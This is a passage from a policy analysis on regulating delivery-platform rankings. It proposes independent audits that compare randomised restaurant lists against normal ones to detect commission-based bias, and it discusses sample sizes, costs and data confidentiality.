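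A cap on advertising could backfire if the platform could still make the organic list worse, as in the model by Janssen and colleagues. The cap would therefore work better with some check on how the platform orders the organic list.

### Independent audits with shuffled lists

An audit could show whether a platform ranks against its users' interests, although it wouldn't change the list directly. The DSA already requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with its duties, but it doesn't require them to shuffle their lists for the auditor.

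In such a test, the platform would randomise the order of suitable restaurants for a small share of visits and give the auditor data on impressions, orders and commission rates, which the auditor could compare with the normal lists. Suppose two groups of restaurants get equally many orders per impression in the randomised lists, but in the normal lists those that pay 30% commission appear in fourth place on average and those that pay 15% in ninth. Unless distance, delivery time or another legitimate factor explains the gap, the ranking probably favours restaurants that pay higher commission.

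The test needs a lot of data because orders are rare. An auditor would need roughly 24,000 impressions of each restaurant to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a conversion rate of 1.8% from one of 2.16%, which is a fifth higher. Many small restaurants wouldn't appear that often in a short test, so the auditor would have to compare groups of restaurants instead of individual ones.

Shuffling the list for a small share of visits would lose few orders. Shuffling A, B and C would average about 89 orders per 1,000 visits instead of 99, a fall of 10%. If the platform shuffled the list for 1% of visits, total orders would fall by about 0.1% during the test. Uber and Expedia have both run such experiments for their own purposes, so the method is practical. A platform could also reuse the data to correct its ranking model for the effect of position.

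Platforms are likely to object more strongly to sharing the data. Commission rates are commercially sensitive, order histories are personal, and a published formula would help merchants cheat. An auditor could work with anonymised records on the platform's own computers and publish only the conclusions. China's rules on recommendation algorithms already require participants in official assessments to keep personal information and commercial secrets confidential.
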